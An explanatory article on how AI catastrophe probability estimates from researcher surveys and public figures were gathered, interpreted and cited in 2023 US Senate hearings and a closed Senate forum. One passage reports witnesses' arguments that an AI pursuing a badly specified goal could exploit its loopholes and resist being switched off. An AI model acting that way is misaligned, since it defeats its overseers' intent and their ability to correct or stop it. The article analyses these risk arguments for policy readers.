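# AI catastrophe statistics in legislative testimony and government reports

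## The figures that officials quote and what they measured

AI catastrophe statistics are estimates of how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause human extinction or a comparably severe and lasting disaster. Since 2023 they have appeared in US congressional hearings, UK parliamentary inquiries and related official papers. There are no past cases to calculate from, so each figure is one person's judgement or a summary of many people's. Most come either from polls of published AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts has run since 2016, or from a few well-known people, mainly the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk.

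A catastrophe estimate is any stated probability of this kind. One person's catastrophe estimate is informally called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". People who share p(doom) figures often don't specify what counts as doom or by when it would happen. Other figures in circulation include the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of one in six for all existential risks combined and one in ten for AI, and the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest.

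### Who answered the surveys, and what they answered

For its 2022 survey, AI Impacts took researchers who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences, and randomly divided them between its own poll and another team's. It wrote to about 4,271 people in the summer of 2022. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports 738 responses, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17 percent. On the questionnaire's opening page, AI Impacts warned that many questions involved substantial uncertainty, and it asked only for "current best guesses".

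The 2023 survey, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, was much larger. They widened the pool from two publication venues to six, found email addresses for 20,066 authors and offered each a $50 reward. About 1,600 of the emails bounced. The researchers received 2,778 replies from the remaining 18,459 addresses, a response rate of 15 percent.

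Both editions included two kinds of question about catastrophe. One question went to all respondents. They were to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist at some point. They then had to divide 100 percentage points among five possible long-run effects on humanity, the worst of which was "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

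Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, came to think that this label was too vague, so she added two questions that name extinction explicitly (Grace, 2022). In both, respondents gave the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but the stated cause differed. It was "future AI advances" in the general version and "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" in the control version. For 2023 the team added a third version, which inserted the words "within the next 100 years" into the general one. Each respondent saw only one version, chosen at random.

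| Edition | Outcome | Answers | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Extremely bad effect, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 559 | 5% | 48% |
| 2022 | Extinction or disempowerment, general version | 149 | 5% | – |
| 2022 | Extinction or disempowerment, control version | 162 | 10% | at least half |
| 2023 | Extremely bad effect, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
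| 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment, general version | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment, control version | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The answers column matters most for 2022. That edition is usually cited as having 738 respondents, but only 311 people answered either of the questions that name extinction. The claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of losing control of AI with fatal results comes from the control version, which 162 people answered, so half is 81 people. Critics of the early editions emphasized such small numbers. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Grace replies that almost everyone who took part answered some version of the extinction question, and that random assignment makes each smaller group a fair sample of the whole. The first point is right for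 2023, when the three versions together drew 2,637 answers, 95 percent of all respondents, but not for 2022, when the share was 42 percent.

### Three claims that sound alike

Officials and journalists have drawn at least three different claims from these results: that the median is 5 percent, that nearly half of researchers say at least 10 percent, and that researchers say there is a 10 percent chance. An invented example shows how these claims differ.

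Suppose eleven researchers answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 40 and 80 percent. The median is the sixth answer, 5 percent. The mean is 173 divided by 11, or about 16 percent. Five of the eleven (45 percent) gave 10 percent or more. The real survey produced similar figures. For the general version of the question in 2023, Grace and colleagues report a median of 5 percent, with 47 percent of respondents at 10 percent or above. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of a debate audience at Harvard, gives the mean of the same answers as 16.2 percent.

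"The median is 5 percent" and "nearly half say at least 10 percent" are both true descriptions of the same answers. "Researchers say there is a 10 percent chance" is false, because in the example only two people said that, while six said less and three said more. It misreports a cut-off that the analysts chose for counting respondents as an estimate from the whole group. The same mistake with a different cut-off would give a different number. For example, 58 percent of the 2023 respondents gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad effect, which a careless reader could take to mean that researchers say 5 percent.

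The mean can also mislead, because a single high answer can raise it substantially. Removing the one researcher who answered 80 from the example lowers the mean from 16 to 9 percent and leaves the median unchanged. A mean of 16 percent is therefore compatible with most respondents giving far lower estimates. *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* (Felton, 2024) reported the 5 percent as the "mean prediction", which understates the actual mean by a factor of three.

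The summary figures don't show how widely respondents disagreed, or how often optimists also gave high estimates of catastrophe. In 2022, according to AI Impacts, 48 percent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad effect at 10 percent or more and 25 percent put it at zero, leaving only about a quarter in between. In 2023, 68 percent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent or higher.

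Grace and colleagues describe the 10 percent threshold inconsistently. They write in the abstract that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave "at least" a 10 percent chance, and in the results section that between 41 and 51 percent gave a chance "greater than" 10 percent. (The 38 comes from the question about extremely bad effects, which the second range leaves out.) "At least" is correct, because the median answer to the control version was exactly 10 percent. If 51 percent of respondents to that version had answered more than 10, the median would be above 10.

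The same clustering of answers at round numbers explains an oddity in the table. Losing control of AI is one of several ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than extinction from AI by any route. Yet its median was twice as high in both years. In 2022, AI Impacts offered two possible explanations: chance differences between the random groups, or people's known tendency to find a specific story more believable than a general one. The 2023 responses suggest that the groups differed less than the medians imply. On the question about losing control, 51 percent of respondents answered 10 percent or more, compared with 47 percent on the general question, and chance could well produce a gap that small. Because people answer in round numbers, the median jumps from 5 percent to 10 once slightly more than half of them answer 10 or more.

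Simpler errors have also appeared as people repeated the figures. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an If Anyone Builds It web page that accompanies a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, attributes the 48 percent to a survey of 738 conference "attendees". The people surveyed were authors of papers, and 559 of them answered that question. The 2022 results were widely repeated, so there were many opportunities for such errors. Five of the ten entries on AI Impacts' list of notable citations of that edition are articles or interviews in *The New York Times*.

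### The edition published in 2026

AI Impacts published the fourth edition of its survey in September 2026, using answers it collected in December 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report by the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, the group sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 percent. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents.

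For the general version of the extinction question, the median rose from 5 to 10 percent and the mean from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. Across all three versions, which drew 1,489 answers, 51 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, reports the same mean and median.

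The median answer on extinction has doubled, but "researchers' fear of extinction has doubled" would be a poor description of the change. The share of respondents answering 10 percent or more is now 51 percent, against about 47 percent when the three 2023 versions are pooled in the same way. That increase of four or five points was enough to move the median from one round number to the next. The increase is somewhat larger than sampling error alone would usually produce, so it is probably real, though the response rate also fell by a third between the two editions, and a change in who replies could have the same effect. Portfolio adds that the survey's researchers think staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which the group draws its names.

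The loose claim that "the median AI researcher says 10 percent" was wrong for the general version of the question in 2022 and 2023. It is right for the new edition's answers, from December 2024, provided that the speaker means the median of those who replied and doesn't describe the outcome as extinction alone.

### Objections and replies

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the best-known criticism of the 2023 survey, collected complaints from researchers on AI Impacts' mailing list. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer", and he particularly objected to being told to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. Grace answered that it is important to know whether most researchers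 consider existential risk a concern, and that the subject deserves "at least one survey".

That reply defends asking the question but doesn't answer Dietterich's technical point. A probability that assumes high-level machine intelligence isn't a forecast. If someone gives an extremely bad effect a 5 percent chance on that assumption, and thinks there is an even chance that such machines will ever exist, the implied chance of an extremely bad effect from them is only 2.5 percent. Anyone who quotes the 38 or 48 percent without the assumption has changed the claim. The extinction versions don't state the assumption, however, and their medians were the same or higher, so the assumption can't have produced the 5 percent.

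Framing effects, which are changes in answers caused by wording alone, are a more serious worry, and the best evidence for them comes from the surveys themselves. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task and, separately, every occupation. Although the questions sound nearly the same, the forecasts gave an even chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. In research by the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament team, college graduates gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower when they first saw examples of rare events, such as the odds of death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X".

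In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace gives several reasons to doubt that this result discredits the 5 percent figure. Someone who means one in a million but feels obliged to give a whole number would type 0 or 1. To her knowledge, the result has appeared only once. Respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of very capable machines also gave numbers similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents, though they had probably encountered comparisons with rare events while thinking about the subject. These are reasonable arguments about quantitatively trained people, but they don't show what AI researchers would say under the other format, because AI Impacts hasn't reported trying it on them.

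Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He complained that the questions specify no mechanism for extinction, and that such vague notions distract from more urgent problems. Grace concedes in the FAQ that it isn't clear how much of the probability respondents place on literal extinction and how much on severe disempowerment, and that there is some evidence that the extinction part is small. When a witness tells a committee that the typical AI researcher puts the risk of *extinction* at 5 percent, that figure also includes severe disempowerment, and nobody has measured the extinction part separately.

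Critics have also questioned who replies. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation, as she does most emails from strangers asking her to do work. She suspects that the sample leans towards junior people and those who want to be heard, and she noted that the six venues include none of the main AI ethics conferences. Other critics raised concerns about funding. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and AI Impacts has had support from funders associated with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that counts AI among the gravest dangers to humanity.

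The group has tried to limit bias from non-response. Its invitations mention "the future of AI progress" but not risk. In 2023, 95 percent of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. Estimates differed little by seniority, which somewhat weakens Mitchell's guess. Only about 10 percent of respondents said that they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought little or very little about them, the median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was still 5 percent. Grace says that money for this work has been easy to find, which leaves little reason to please funders, and that much of it went to paying respondents to reduce bias.

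The strongest of these checks is the one on people who had hardly considered the subject, because committed worriers can't explain a result that holds without them. The Harvard event shows how much self-selection can matter. People who had chosen to attend a public discussion of AI and existential risk answered a slightly altered form of the general version, and their median before the event fell in the band from 40 to 60 percent. The study lists other possible reasons for the gap, including the altered wording and the two years that had passed, but a tenfold difference on nearly the same question is hard to attribute to wording.

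In 2023, 85 percent of the researchers whom AI Impacts reached didn't reply, and no analysis can say for certain what they think. If 47 percent of respondents gave a probability of 10 percent or more, they make up about 7 percent of everyone who received a working invitation. Officials who say "nearly half of AI researchers" are inferring the views of the whole group from those who replied. That inference is fairly good, and better than most surveys of the field allow, but a careful official would say "nearly half of those who responded".

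The two sides largely agree on the last objection. Dietterich doubts that most respondents perform a careful risk analysis. Grace and colleagues write that their participants are experts in AI and not in forecasting, that specialists have often forecast badly, and that the answers are not a "reliable guide to objective truth". Grace defends collecting them anyway on the grounds that policy always relies on some guess about the future, and that people had often said nobody working in AI was worried. The surveys decisively refute that claim, but they are much weaker evidence that the chance of catastrophe is 5 or 10 percent.

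### Personal estimates

The other common source of figures is individuals' personal estimates. Three matter most for official debates: Hinton's 10 to 20 percent, which members of Congress have quoted; Amodei's 10 to 25 percent, which he later gave as 25 percent; and Musk's figure of about 20 percent. None comes with a published calculation. The percentages are similar, but they agree only if they refer to the same outcome over the same period.

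The number 20 recurs in the quotations collected on the If Anyone Builds It page. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, said in 2023 that he arrived at around a 20 percent probability that things turn out "catastrophic". In the same year Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI safety, put the probability that most humans die within ten years of building powerful AI at 20 percent. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said "like 20 percent or something" when an interviewer asked about her chance of dying from AI before 2100. A table of p(doom) values would list all three as 20, even though they are estimates of different events over different periods.

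Christiano also gave a 46 percent probability that humanity will have somehow irreversibly messed up its future within the same ten years. He could therefore honestly answer a question about "doom" with either 20 or 46 percent, depending on whether doom requires mass death. Estimates also change over time. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, stated a p(doom) above 80 percent in 2023 and said it had been about 20 percent two years before.

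Hinton has given more than one figure too. In 2024 he said he actually thought the risk of the existential threat was "more than 50 percent". International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that in September 2026 he told the BBC programme *Newsnight* that a 10 percent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade didn't seem an unreasonable estimate, though he added that nobody knows how to estimate it. These statements needn't conflict, because the higher figure has no time limit and concerns an existential threat, which can be broader than everyone's death. But a committee that hears "Hinton says 10 to 20 percent" can't tell that he has put his own view at more than twice the top of that range. And if a speaker adjusts a public figure to account for colleagues who worry less, the figure partly reflects their opinions, so it isn't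 independent of a survey of those colleagues.

People usually drop hedges like this when they repeat a claim. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity* reports Hinton's remark to the BBC as a 10 percent probability that AI will wipe out humanity, perhaps in as little as ten years, and omits his caveat that nobody knows how to estimate it.

The If Anyone Builds It page collects these numbers but questions their usefulness, arguing that a single p(doom) combines two different beliefs, that the world can't prevent a catastrophe and that it could but won't. This distinction is central for legislators, because an estimate that assumes no new laws can't forecast what happens once laws pass. Speakers seldom say which kind of estimate they are quoting.

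The Statement on AI Risk contains no probability, though people sometimes cite it as if it were a measurement. The Center for AI Safety published the one-sentence statement in May 2023. It says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of others signed it, including the heads of leading AI companies, but the signatories don't share an estimate of the risk. They include Hendrycks, whose estimate is above 80 percent, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, whose guess in 2011 was "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". The signatures are evidence that many prominent people take the risk seriously, but they don't measure its size.

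### Two sources that ask differently

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI*, Karanam describes how she and her colleagues sorted 3,718 of the answers into topics by hand. Roughly 126 people, or 3.4 percent, named existential risk, and a further 4.0 percent named the problem of aligning or controlling AI. Malicious use was the most common topic at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs.

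Karanam presents this as a corrective to the extinction headlines, and it does correct them about what occupies researchers. But it doesn't contradict the AI Impacts medians, because a person can think that AI has a 5 percent chance of ending or permanently crippling humanity, regard its misuse by criminals as nearly certain, and name misuse as the greater worry. The 2023 AI Impacts survey found much the same ordering. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 86 percent of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, more than for any other scenario. Both methods introduce bias, because mentioning extinction puts the idea into people's heads and asking only for their top worry hides the others. An official who quotes the 3 percent as the share of researchers who believe in existential risk makes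 the same sort of mistake as one who quotes the 10 percent as researchers' estimate.

The second source is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasoning and then revise their answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports three rounds, held in late 2025 with 272 experts, who rated 24 risks. The experts gave 18 of the 24 a more than 10 percent probability of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if organisations and governments carry on as they are. With practical, affordable countermeasures, that number fell to five, including weapons and cyberattacks, and inequality and unemployment.

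"Catastrophic" has a much lower threshold here than in any of the figures above. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives as examples more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or harm on the scale of a collapse of democratic norms. A financial loss of more than $100 billion would therefore qualify even if nobody died. The percentages are also means, which a minority of very high answers can pull upwards, whereas the usual AI Impacts headline figure is a median.

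The 18 results also don't give one overall probability of catastrophe. Suppose each risk had a probability of exactly 10 percent. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85 percent. If all 18 were different descriptions of the same disaster, it would be 10 percent. The experts judged each risk separately, so the study doesn't show where the chance falls between those limits. NDTV nonetheless reported that the experts had found "a 10 per cent chance" of catastrophic harm from AI systems within five years, a few lines below its version of Hinton's 10 percent estimate for the death of everyone.

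## The US Senate hearings of 2023

On 25 July 2023, Amodei, Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, testified for more than two hours to a US Senate subcommittee about AI-assisted biological attacks, loss of control over machines and threats to all of humanity. They gave dates, growth rates and sums of money, but none of them gave an estimate of the risk of catastrophe, and no senator asked for one.

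The Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law had held an earlier hearing on AI on 16 May. The witnesses were Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry; and Christina Montgomery of IBM. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing an imitation of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. Speakers in July recalled that recording, some ideas for regulation and a warning from Altman, which Bengio repeated as "if this technology goes wrong, it could go terribly wrong", but none recalled a figure from the May hearing. Altman warned about how bad the outcome could be without saying how likely it was, and most of the warnings in July had the same form.

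### The numbers given on 25 July

The official record is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Each witness also submitted a longer written statement: *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) and *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*. The numbers about future AI in these documents are catastrophe estimates, dates for human-level AI, dates for a specific misuse, and economic figures. The table gives the main ones and the sources where they first appeared.

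| Kind | Figure | Witness | Root source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe estimate | None | – | – |
| Human-level AI | A few years to two decades | Bengio | His own judgement |
| Human-level AI | 5 to 20 years | Russell | Hinton, with no reference |
| Human-level AI | Possibly within a decade | Russell | Demis Hassabis, interviewed by The Verge |
| Human-level AI | Possible "from now onwards" | Russell | Unnamed researcher, in the Financial Times |
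| Specific misuse (biological attack) | 2 to 3 years | Amodei | Anthropic's own study and projection |
| Economic | $14 quadrillion in benefits | Russell | His own calculation |
| Economic | $20 billion invested in three months | Russell | Ian Hogarth, in the Financial Times |

Bengio came closest to a catastrophe estimate when Blumenthal asked whether countermeasures were within reach. He said that, by his calculations, the right regulation could cut the probability of a rogue AI appearing "by maybe a factor of 100". Legislators can't tell how much risk that would remove without knowing the starting probability. A cut from 20 percent to 0.2 percent would remove almost 20 percentage points of risk, while a cut from 0.1 percent to 0.001 percent would remove only about a tenth of a point. Bengio didn't give the starting probability or the calculations, and nobody asked him for either. Blumenthal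 kept the record open for two weeks so that senators could send written questions, but the contents list of the printed volume shows no replies.

Amodei later publicly put the likelihood of a threat to all of humanity as high as one in four, but that estimate did not come up under questioning at this hearing and is not in his written testimony. The most he wrote there about the likelihood was that such long-term risks might sound like science fiction but were "at least potentially real". He advised the senators to work first on nearer dangers, as practice for addressing the long-term ones.

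### How soon human-level AI might arrive

Bengio wrote that he used to expect human-level AI to take between a few decades and a century, but now found a few years to two decades plausible. He attributed the same view to Hinton and to Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, who had both shared the Turing Award with him, but he cited no statement by either.

Russell gave no date of his own for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as machines that match or exceed human abilities in every relevant dimension. He thought that more data and computing power probably wouldn't be enough, that several conceptual breakthroughs were still missing, and that it was very hard to predict when they would come. Instead, he quoted other people. Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had said he wouldn't be surprised by something like AGI within the next decade. Russell took the quote from an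 unnamed researcher from an essay by Hogarth, a technology investor. His footnote for Hinton cites a New York Times article in which Hinton said he had once thought AGI was 30 to 50 years away or more, but Hinton's current estimate of 5 to 20 years has no footnote.

Hinton's opinion appears in two of the three written testimonies, so a senator who counted Bengio and Russell as separate sources for a short timeline would have counted some of the same evidence twice. Russell added that every AI researcher he had spoken to in the past year felt AGI was much closer than previously estimated, a claim based only on his own conversations. None of the three testimonies cites the 2022 AI Impacts survey or any other survey.

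In the second round of questions, Blumenthal told the witnesses that they all seemed to agree superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away", but they had not agreed on that. Amodei replied that truly autonomous models would take longer than the two to three years he had given for biological risks, though perhaps not a great deal longer. Bengio said there was a lot of uncertainty and repeated his estimate of a few years or a couple of decades, the early end of which Blumenthal had attributed to the whole panel.

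### When AI might help with a biological attack

Amodei devoted most of his time to biological weapons. For six months Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had studied whether language models could supply the steps in making them that require specialist knowledge not found on Google or in textbooks. The models of the time could fill in some of those steps, "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this, Amodei wrote that there was a substantial risk that in two to three years models would be able to fill in all the missing steps if nobody put safeguards in place.

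Amodei supported the extrapolation with three growth rates. The number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold each year, the speed of chips was doubling every one to two years, and the efficiency of algorithms was doubling every year. Together, these rates multiply the effective computing power used in training by 6 to 20 each year, or by roughly 180 to 8,000 over three years. He cited no source for them, although he said he had been among the first to document the trend, at OpenAI in 2018. Even if the rates were right, they don't show how much more computing power a model would need before it could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, so the date depends on Anthropic's judgement of how much is needed. Amodei only outlined the company's unpublished study and offered senators a private briefing on the rest, so the public evidence for the date was Anthropic's own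 account of its work.

Unlike most catastrophe estimates, this forecast is one people can check once the time is up. Amodei made this easier by naming 2025 or 2026 at the end of the hearing, with "maybe even some chance of 2024". But the absence of an attack wouldn't prove him wrong, because he was forecasting what models would be able to do without safeguards, and his own company was already adding them.

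Blumenthal had read the testimony before the hearing, and in his opening statement he said that "a number of you" had put the most severe biological dangers two years away. Only Amodei had given a date for them, and he had said two to three years, so Blumenthal attributed one company's estimate to several experts and dropped its upper end. He then said that the time might be even shorter because chips were growing in number and speed and algorithms were improving. Amodei had already used those three factors to reach his estimate, so Blumenthal was counting them twice.

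The other two witnesses supported the biological warning with results from existing systems. Russell described an experiment with students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which chatbots, within an hour, suggested four pathogens that might cause a pandemic and explained how to produce them from synthetic DNA. Bengio made a similar point and linked to the same preprint. Russell also cited researchers who had used an AI system for drug discovery to look for toxic molecules instead, and who in under six hours obtained 40,000 that it predicted to be toxic. Other scientists can examine these published results, so they are better evidence than Amodei's date for what AI could do in 2023, but they don't show whether anyone could have carried out the instructions in a laboratory.

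The press covered the biological threat first. Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) opened with it and quoted Amodei on the knowledge that would-be attackers lack.

### The economic figures

Russell estimated that general-purpose AI would be worth $14 quadrillion, the largest number given that day. He assumed that AI could raise everyone on Earth to a respectable standard of living, which would increase world output roughly tenfold, and converted the future gains into a present value. He didn't state his discount rate, which strongly affects the result. World output is about $100 trillion a year, so a tenfold increase adds about $900 trillion a year. If that gain began immediately and lasted forever, it would be worth $14 quadrillion at a discount rate of about 6.4 percent and $30 quadrillion at 3 percent.

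Russell used this figure to explain why companies wouldn't stop by themselves. He compared the prize to a magnet that pulls harder as developers get closer, and cited current investment as evidence. In his written testimony, he followed Hogarth in saying that eight organisations had raised $20 billion to develop AGI in the first three months of 2023, or about $6.7 billion a month. When he spoke, he said he had seen numbers of roughly $10 billion a month, about 50% more, but didn't give a source. He compared both figures with the National Science Foundation's budget, and each time put the investment at about ten times as much.

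### What the witnesses relied on instead

Without a probability, the case for taking extinction seriously rested mainly on an argument about goals. Bengio compared giving an AI system a goal to writing a contract. No contract can cover every circumstance, so the other party can keep to its wording and still defeat its purpose. An AI system with a badly specified goal could do the same, and it might also resist being switched off, since that would stop it from reaching the goal. People usually close loopholes after somebody has exploited them, but Bengio argued that they might get only a few chances with a system more capable than its makers. Russell made a similar argument with King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. He added that the problem is worse with language models, because they learn to imitate people and nobody knows what goals they acquire in the process.

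This argument explains how a disaster could happen, and it would be equally valid if the chance were 1 percent or 50. Both men based their case for urgent action on the size of the stakes. Bengio acknowledged a lot of uncertainty about the most extreme risks but leaned towards prudence because the possible harm was so great. He also quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had written that no plane would be allowed to take off if experts disagreed this much about whether it would land safely. Russell recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine" in 1933, a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell wrote that it was better to prepare early and have time to spare than to prepare too late.

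The argument from stakes is reasonable, but it requires the probability of catastrophe to be more than negligible, and the senators heard that probability described only in words, without numbers. Some of the descriptions were misleading. Bengio twice warned against waiting for a "black swan" event, which he defined as one with low probability and high impact, but his own estimate that year was around 20 percent, which few people would call low. Bengio also thanked Hendrycks, whose estimate was far higher, for comments on the testimony, so at least two people involved had estimates that the testimony left out.

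Russell cited one set of explicit risk limits, those for nuclear reactors. As he remembered it, regulators at first accepted one major core accident in 10,000 years, then one in a million years, and by the time of the hearing one in 10 million. He wanted a similar understanding of AI systems and said that the field was in its infancy. An estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe would have let senators compare it with the reactor limits. For instance, a 5 percent chance of disaster over a century would be about one in 2,000 a year, some 5,000 times the latest limit as Russell described it.

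The witnesses' reputations also lent weight to their testimony. Blumenthal introduced Bengio as one of the "godfathers" of AI, called the panel one of the most distinguished he had seen in Congress and described their accounts of the dangers as objective and based on fact. Amodei and Russell both referred to the Statement on AI Risk. Russell quoted it in full and pointed out that all three witnesses had signed it. The statement was useful evidence that concern went beyond the panel, but the witnesses' own signatures added nothing to their testimony.

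The Center for AI Policy wanted Congress to take extinction seriously. Its *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) commended witnesses and senators for a substantive discussion of existential risks, despite the lack of a figure.

### Figures that senators brought themselves

The senators also cited figures, but few concerned the future. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, cited the most, taking them from the press. He asked Amodei about a reported $300 million investment by Google in Anthropic for a stake of at least 10 percent, and Amodei agreed that this sounded broadly correct. Hawley also mentioned reports that Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was close to 49 percent. He entered a Wall Street Journal article into the record and read from it that workers in Kenya had been paid between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour to screen violent and sexual material for ChatGPT.

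Amy Klobuchar said that about half the states had laws giving people control over the use of their name, image and voice, and Marsha Blackburn described a country singer who had to refresh a Spotify playlist 13 times before it offered a song by a woman. Neither named a source. These figures fit the subjects the senators said they wanted to legislate on, which were corporate power, workers, elections and artists' rights. Blumenthal spoke about extinction more than his colleagues did but gave no figure for it. His only numbers about the future were shortened versions of the witnesses' figures.

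### LeCun's testimony in September

Eight weeks later, on 19 September, LeCun gave a different Senate committee a much calmer account. He wrote in *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023) that even the most powerful AI systems were "quite far from approximating human intelligence". He pointed out that a child can readily learn to clear a table and fill a dishwasher, which no domestic robot could yet do. The misuses he named were phishing and misinformation. His written testimony contains no catastrophe estimate, no date for human-level AI and no mention of extinction.

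LeCun's assessment of the technology is closer to the July testimony than his tone suggests. Russell also thought that language models lacked memory and the ability to plan, and Bengio wrote that he and LeCun both believed AI still lacked aspects of reasoning. LeCun's phrase describes the systems of 2023, so it is compatible with the timeline of a few years to two decades that Bengio had attributed to him. But Russell thought that the missing pieces could appear without warning and that governments should act before they did, whereas LeCun discussed the dangers of AI as the ordinary kind that every new technology brings.

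The clearest disagreement was over whether companies should release their models for anyone to use. LeCun argued that openness makes AI safer, because many outsiders can test a model and repair its weaknesses. In July Amodei had accepted this for small and medium-sized models but not for the most powerful ones, because a company that releases a model can no longer monitor its use or cut off users who abuse it. Each position suited the speaker's employer, since Meta was giving its models away and Anthropic was selling access to models it did not release.

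The September hearing focused on national security, as did the figures in its opening statements. In Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, says that by his own data China had 29 universities meeting a basic standard for training AI engineers, compared with 159 in the United States. During questioning, the chairman, Mark Warner, named the loss of trust in elections and in financial markets as the most immediate harms. Marco Rubio asked whether an authoritarian state might start a war on the advice of a flawed AI system, but neither senator asked LeCun about extinction.

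Few senators could compare the two accounts. The attendance lists in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Open Hearing* (2024) and the Senate Judiciary Committee's record show five senators present in July and fourteen in September. Only Jon Ossoff of Georgia attended both hearings, and he asked no questions in July.

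## The Senate's closed forum on "doomsday scenarios"

On 6 December 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, asked 17 people in a closed meeting how likely an AI catastrophe was. No senator had asked this at the July hearing. The meeting, titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", was the eighth of nine AI Insight Forums, which Schumer hosted with senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young. Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend them to have.

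### How a forum differs from a hearing

A Senate committee normally holds a hearing in public, and its members question the witnesses in turn. The Senate then prints a transcript with the prepared statements and any documents senators submit, as the Judiciary Committee did for its July hearing. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, quotes Schumer's view that the "traditional approach of committee hearings" was not sufficient for AI.

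The forums were not part of any committee. The four hosts wrote in the U.S. Senate policy roadmap of May 2024 that they had acted as moderators so that experts could challenge one another, and had invited all their colleagues and relevant staff. Axios (2023) described the meetings as closed-door sessions. According to the *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023), the hosts asked participants for written statements of up to five pages. The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists 15 of these statements but no transcript, so most of what is known about the discussion comes from what attendees told reporters.

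### Thirty seconds for a p(doom)

Miller reports that Schumer began by giving each participant thirty seconds or less to state a p(doom) and a "p(hope)" for artificial general intelligence. According to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*, one participant called the exercise "kind of surreal" and said that answers varied widely and some people declined to give one. Neither account specifies the time period or the exact outcome that the probabilities covered. Schumer confirmed that the subject had come up but wouldn't give his own number.

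Three participants described their answers to Miller. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe, gave a double-digit figure. He thought the exact number hardly mattered, and said the odds of a coin flip (50 percent), two heads in a row (25 percent) or Russian roulette (about 17 percent) would all be "unacceptably high".

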